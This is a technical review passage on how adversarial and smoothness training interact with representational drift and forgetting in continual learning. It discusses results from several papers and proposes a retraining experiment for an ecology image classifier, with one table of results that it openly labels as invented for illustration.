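Making an encoder less sensitive can spread its classes out relative to the distance between them. Rajput (2026), in *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot*, trained small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and measured their class layout, defined as

$$\frac{\text{mean distance between pictures of the same class}}{\text{mean distance between class centres}},$$

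with all distances measured between representations. A lower ratio means tighter classes. The table also gives the accuracy of a simple classifier fitted to the last layer's features, on clean pictures and with Gaussian noise of strength 0.1.

| Training | Jacobian norm | Layout, clean | Layout, noisy | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 34.58 | 1.093 | 1.584 | 68.2% | 52.4% |
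| PGD | 2.99 | 1.353 | 1.461 | 67.3% | 63.8% |
| virtual adversarial | 5.01 | 1.276 | 1.524 | 78.8% | 67.6% |
| noisy copies | 13.09 | 1.074 | 1.262 | 78.7% | 73.7% |
| encoder matching | 8.08 | 0.904 | 1.050 | 79.6% | 72.9% |

PGD training gave the smallest Jacobian norm and the loosest feature layout on clean images, but it kept 94.8% of its accuracy under noise, compared with 76.8% for ordinary training. Its layout was also tighter than ordinary training's once the noise reached 0.1. A loose layout on clean images therefore doesn't mean that the features are unstable when the input changes.

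Rajput's explanation is that PGD training suppresses sensitivity in the worst direction at each picture but can leave it in other directions. This can't fully explain the result, because the Jacobian norm, which adds up sensitivity over all directions, fell more than tenfold. The norm also depends on the scale of the features, unlike the layout ratio. If PGD training halved every distance between representations, the norm would halve and the layout would stay the same. Since PGD training loosened the layout, it must have moved the class centres closer together relative to the spread within each class. A measure of sensitivity near individual pictures can't detect that change.

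Layout was also a poor predictor of accuracy. Virtual adversarial training gave a looser layout than ordinary training but about ten points more clean accuracy. The PGD figures for sensitivity and clean layout are averages over three training runs, while the other methods had one run each, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

These results describe how the classes are arranged at one time and don't measure representational drift. Retraining can rotate a layout or leave it in place, whether the classes are tightly or loosely grouped. The experiment's one comparison relevant to drift used CKA, which measures how similarly two networks relate pictures to one another. CKA was 0.91 between the ordinary and PGD networks and 0.88 between the ordinary and encoder-matching networks, so switching to a smoother training method preserved most of those relations. But these figures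 come from an earlier set of runs that Rajput did not repeat, and CKA ignores rotation.

### Holding slopes in place as well as features

Learning new tasks can make a smooth network rough again. In *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning*, Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this with gradient projection, which removes the part of each weight update that would change how the network responds to images from earlier tasks.

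Let $z$ be the input that an old picture produces at some layer. A weight change $\Delta W$ leaves that layer's output for the picture unchanged if

$$\Delta W\,z = 0.$$

After each task, gradient projection memory (GPM) finds the main directions among the inputs to each layer. It then removes the part of every later weight update that acts on those directions. If no layer's updates act on its inputs from old pictures, the features and outputs for those pictures stay the same.

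Fixed features can still become more sensitive. Suppose every old picture has a redness of 0 and the encoder is $(3x_1, x_2)$. Changing it to $(3x_1, 10x_2)$ moves none of the old features, but a small change in redness now has ten times the effect. Ru and colleagues therefore add another condition,

$$\Delta W\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x} = 0,$$

which also keeps the slopes at the old pictures unchanged. They call the combination double gradient projection. It requires no stored pictures, only the directions to avoid.

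At the first layer, $z$ is the picture itself, so $\partial z/\partial x$ is the identity matrix and the condition forbids any change to that layer. Freezing it badly limited later learning, so the researchers gave each task its own first layer. In the tests on photographs, they also gave each task its own final layer, so the network must be given the task each picture belongs to. For the other layers, they saved computation by fixing only the sum of the slopes over all pixels, which allows an increase at one pixel to offset a decrease at another.

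The networks trained on ten tasks in sequence, with a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input image. Each digit task rearranges the pixels differently. The results are averages over five runs and all ten tasks.

| Method added to the smoothness penalty | Digits, clean | Digits, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 36.8% | 14.1% | 19.4% | 10.3% |
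| EWC | 84.9% | 39.4% | 30.5% | 12.6% |
| GPM | 97.2% | 70.4% | 53.7% | 34.4% |
| double gradient projection | 97.6% | 81.6% | 48.0% | 36.6% |

On the digits, fixing the slopes as well as the features raised accuracy under attack by 11 points without reducing clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy under attack by 2.2 points but lowered clean accuracy by 5.7 points. Ru and colleagues suggest that the extra constraint leaves less room to learn new tasks. GPM alone preserved most of the robustness on CIFAR-100, which suggests that fixing a smooth network's features also preserves much of its smoothness.

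The attacks were weaker than usual, with a limit of 2/255 for AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, because stronger ones defeated every method after two or three new tasks. The results under a one-step attack look unreliable as a measure of robustness, because every method scored higher on attacked CIFAR-100 images than on clean ones. Plain training, for example, scored 46.5% on attacked images and 19.4% on clean ones.

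Ru and colleagues also tracked how the gradients of the outputs for pictures from the first task changed during later learning. These gradients are vanilla saliency maps. With double gradient projection, their similarity to the original maps declined only slowly.

The paper makes the most explicit claim of a conflict. It argues that EWC and the smoothness penalty interfere because they push weight updates in different directions, and points out that several continual-learning methods did little better than plain training. The evidence for interference is weak. EWC more than doubled clean accuracy on the digits, and the experiments don't include EWC without a defence against attacks, so they don't show how much the smoothness penalty reduced its benefit.

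An update can also make a model less robust on particular images while improving its average robustness. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) proposes adversarially fine-tuning the new version with a penalty for losing robustness on examples that the old version classified correctly. In tests on image classifiers, this reduced the number of newly successful attacks more than competing methods did. The method stabilises the model's decisions but allows its features to change.

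Similarity between versions may help an attacker use one version to attack another. *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning* (2025) tested attacks computed on versions from different stages of training. In one test, a one-step attack succeeded nearly half the time despite defences designed for continual learning. The paper doesn't establish that stable features cause this, but its results are a reason to test new versions against attacks made for old ones.

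### Smoothing while learning new text tasks

*Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* tests AdvCL, a three-part method that combines smoothing with control over the features. AdvCL trains a small set of weights added to a frozen language model, Llama 3.2 3B, on six text tasks in sequence.

- A smoothing loss alters a quarter of the examples in each batch to raise the loss, then trains the model to answer them correctly. The alterations apply to the vectors that represent the words.
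- A clipping loss discourages features that are too similar to the current task's average feature vector.
- An alignment loss alters some examples so that their features move towards the previous task's average, then trains the model to answer those correctly.

Like the alignment loss, *Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning* (2025) uses adversarial alterations for a purpose other than smoothness. It alters new images until their representations resemble those of an old class, then uses them in place of stored old images to limit drift.

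Average forgetting, the drop from a task's best score to its final score, was 3.42 points with plain sequential training, 2.70 with smoothing, 2.20 with alignment and 1.50 with all three parts. On attacked examples, smoothing alone reduced forgetting from 8.78 to 4.04 points, and all three parts together reduced it to 2.76.

Adding smoothing to EWC also reduced forgetting, from 3.51 to 3.40 points on ordinary text and from 10.12 to 4.18 points under attack, and improved final performance in both cases. This is evidence against a general conflict between EWC and smoothness training, at least when most of the network is frozen.

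The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment that varied the smoothing limit. The last column shows the average of each task's best score, calculated by adding five sixths of the forgetting to the final score. The fraction is five sixths because the last task has no later training to lower its score.

| Smoothing limit | Final score | Forgetting | Average best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.21 | 3.42 | 58.1 |
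| 0.05 | 55.75 | 2.70 | 58.0 |
| 0.10 | 55.90 | 2.70 | 58.2 |
| 0.15 | 53.87 | 6.04 | 58.9 |
| 0.20 | 54.78 | 4.90 | 58.9 |
| 0.25 | 55.70 | 3.06 | 58.3 |
| 0.30 | 56.66 | 1.55 | 58.0 |

The average best score hardly changed, so the low forgetting at 0.30 doesn't come from learning the tasks less well initially. But the effect of smoothing reversed twice as the limit grew. The paper suggests that medium-sized alterations interfere with clean examples without giving a consistent smoothing signal. The reversals could also be due to chance, because each task had only 200 test examples. That gives a standard error of about 3.5 points for an accuracy near 55%, although using the same examples before and after later training removes some of that error. Searching more thoroughly for alterations at a fixed limit of 0.10 also increased forgetting, from 2.70 points with one step to 3.93 with ten.

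None of this measures how far the features of the same text moved. Alignment slightly reduced the distances the paper measured between the features of neighbouring tasks, but the features of two tasks can move closer together while both drift a long way.

### Changing the loss gradually

Another recent method uses the word "smoothing" for something different. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, replace the sudden switch from an old training loss to a new one with a gradual change:

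$$J_\alpha = (1-\alpha)J_{\text{old}} + \alpha J_{\text{new}}.$$

$\alpha$ starts at 0 and rises to 1 over a set number of steps, after which the network trains on the new loss alone. Computing the old loss requires stored examples or continued access to the old data.

They tested this on sequences of 100 CIFAR-10 tasks. In one version, each task shuffled the meaning of the labels, so the same features remained useful and only the final layer needed to change. They used cosine similarity to compare each layer's activations with those after the first task. With loss smoothing, activations in the second-to-last layer drifted much less than with ordinary training, although the final predictions changed by a similar amount. Loss smoothing also improved accuracy on the new tasks, especially later in the sequence.

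So less drift can go with better learning. Si and Qin found the opposite when they strengthened their anchor, perhaps because the penalty applied throughout the new task. Patil and colleagues saw accuracy fall when they kept the old loss active throughout each task, which fits this explanation. But the shuffled labels are an unusually favourable case, since every old feature remains useful. A project that starts to distinguish red squirrels from grey ones may need features the old encoder lacked.

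The benefit extended to a more realistic case, in which a vision transformer trained on ImageNet learned to classify pictures from DomainNet, which includes several visual styles. Compared with an abrupt switch, loss smoothing preserved more ImageNet accuracy and slightly improved DomainNet accuracy. It also gave better DomainNet accuracy than mixing in ImageNet data at a constant rate for the same length of time.

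Loss smoothing controls how the objective changes during training, not how the network responds to a change in the picture. Smoothness in the weights is a separate property, where a small change to the weights has little effect on the loss. As the linear encoder showed, making an encoder less sensitive to the picture doesn't make it less sensitive to its weights.

Retraining changes the weights, so weight smoothness protects against it more directly. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) argues that training on a new task acts like an adversarial attack on the old one, because the updates tend to align with weight changes that damage performance on the old one. According to the paper, gradient projection removes the part of this alignment that comes from the forward pass but leaves the part from the backward pass.

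### A joint test

A search of one large preprint server found no study that varied input smoothness and measured how far the representations of the same inputs moved across retraining. AdvCL varies input smoothness but measures forgetting instead of this movement. The loss-smoothing experiments track the movement without varying input smoothness. Such a study could adapt the design of *On the Effectiveness of Lipschitz-Driven Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (2022), which computes a Lipschitz penalty on stored old examples.

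The ecologists could run one on pictures from four successive years.

1. Train two original networks on the first year, one in the ordinary way and one with a sensitivity penalty. The one-direction model predicts less conflict when the original is already smooth.
2. Retrain each network on the second, third and fourth years in turn. Use every combination of four smoothness weights and four anchor weights, with zero among the values for each.
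3. Anchor to the latest version in the main runs. Repeat a few settings with the anchor on the original.
4. Use at least five random seeds for every combination. That makes 160 sequences of three retrainings, so encoder matching is a more practical choice than ten-step PGD. Adversarial training can then be used to check the most informative settings.
5. Keep the training length and all other settings the same. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) points out that weight penalties, dropout and early stopping also favour smooth functions, so changing them would blur the comparison.
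6. As a control, train again on the first year's pictures with only the seed changed. *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021) notes that random starting weights and batches are enough to make networks of similar accuracy disagree.

The main comparison should be between settings whose clean accuracies are within about one point of each other. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that the share of predictions on which two networks differ is at most the sum of their error rates. Two networks that are each 95% accurate can disagree on at most 10% of pictures, while two that are each 80% accurate can disagree on up to 40%. A penalty that raises accuracy could therefore reduce changes in prediction without making the features more stable. The ecologists should still report the settings outside the one-point range, since combining the penalties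 may lower accuracy.

For each version, researchers would measure clean accuracy, worst-case accuracy on shifts not used in tuning, and the encoder's Jacobian norm, divided by the typical length of the feature vectors so that rescaling doesn't count as smoothing. They would measure drift on a fixed probe set by cosine similarity, CKA and the accuracy of searches in the old index.

The table shows invented results for an ordinary original network. Sensitivity is given relative to that network, and a drift of 0 means no movement.

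| Penalties during retraining | Sensitivity | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| smoothness only | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| anchor only | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| both, if the aims conflict | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| both, if they are compatible | 0.4 | 0.10 |

The results would support the view that the aims conflict only if, at matched clean accuracy, every setting with both penalties lost some of the smoothness or stability that one penalty achieves alone. A single setting that achieved both would show that the conflict is avoidable, provided the result held for new seeds. If drift fell as the smoothness weight rose without an anchor, smoothness would be helping stability directly. If the conflict appeared only with the ordinary original encoder, the remedy would be to smooth the encoder before building an index.

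Five seeds per setting are enough to detect large effects. If drift has a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds, the difference in mean drift between two settings has a standard error of about 0.03. Five seeds would easily distinguish a mean drift of 0.35 from 0.10, but not 0.12 from 0.10.

Worst-case accuracy under shift shows whether a conflict matters in practice. If adding the anchor raises sensitivity from 0.4 to 0.7 but accuracy on snowy pictures stays the same, the ecologists can keep the anchor. When both penalties appear to succeed, saliency maps can help explain why. In an earlier test on chest X-rays, Rajput found that encoder matching raised the cosine similarity between the maps of clean and noisy pictures from 0.53 to 0.72. But maps can also be stable because the network relies on the same clearing every year, so they can't replace tests of the same animals against new backgrounds.
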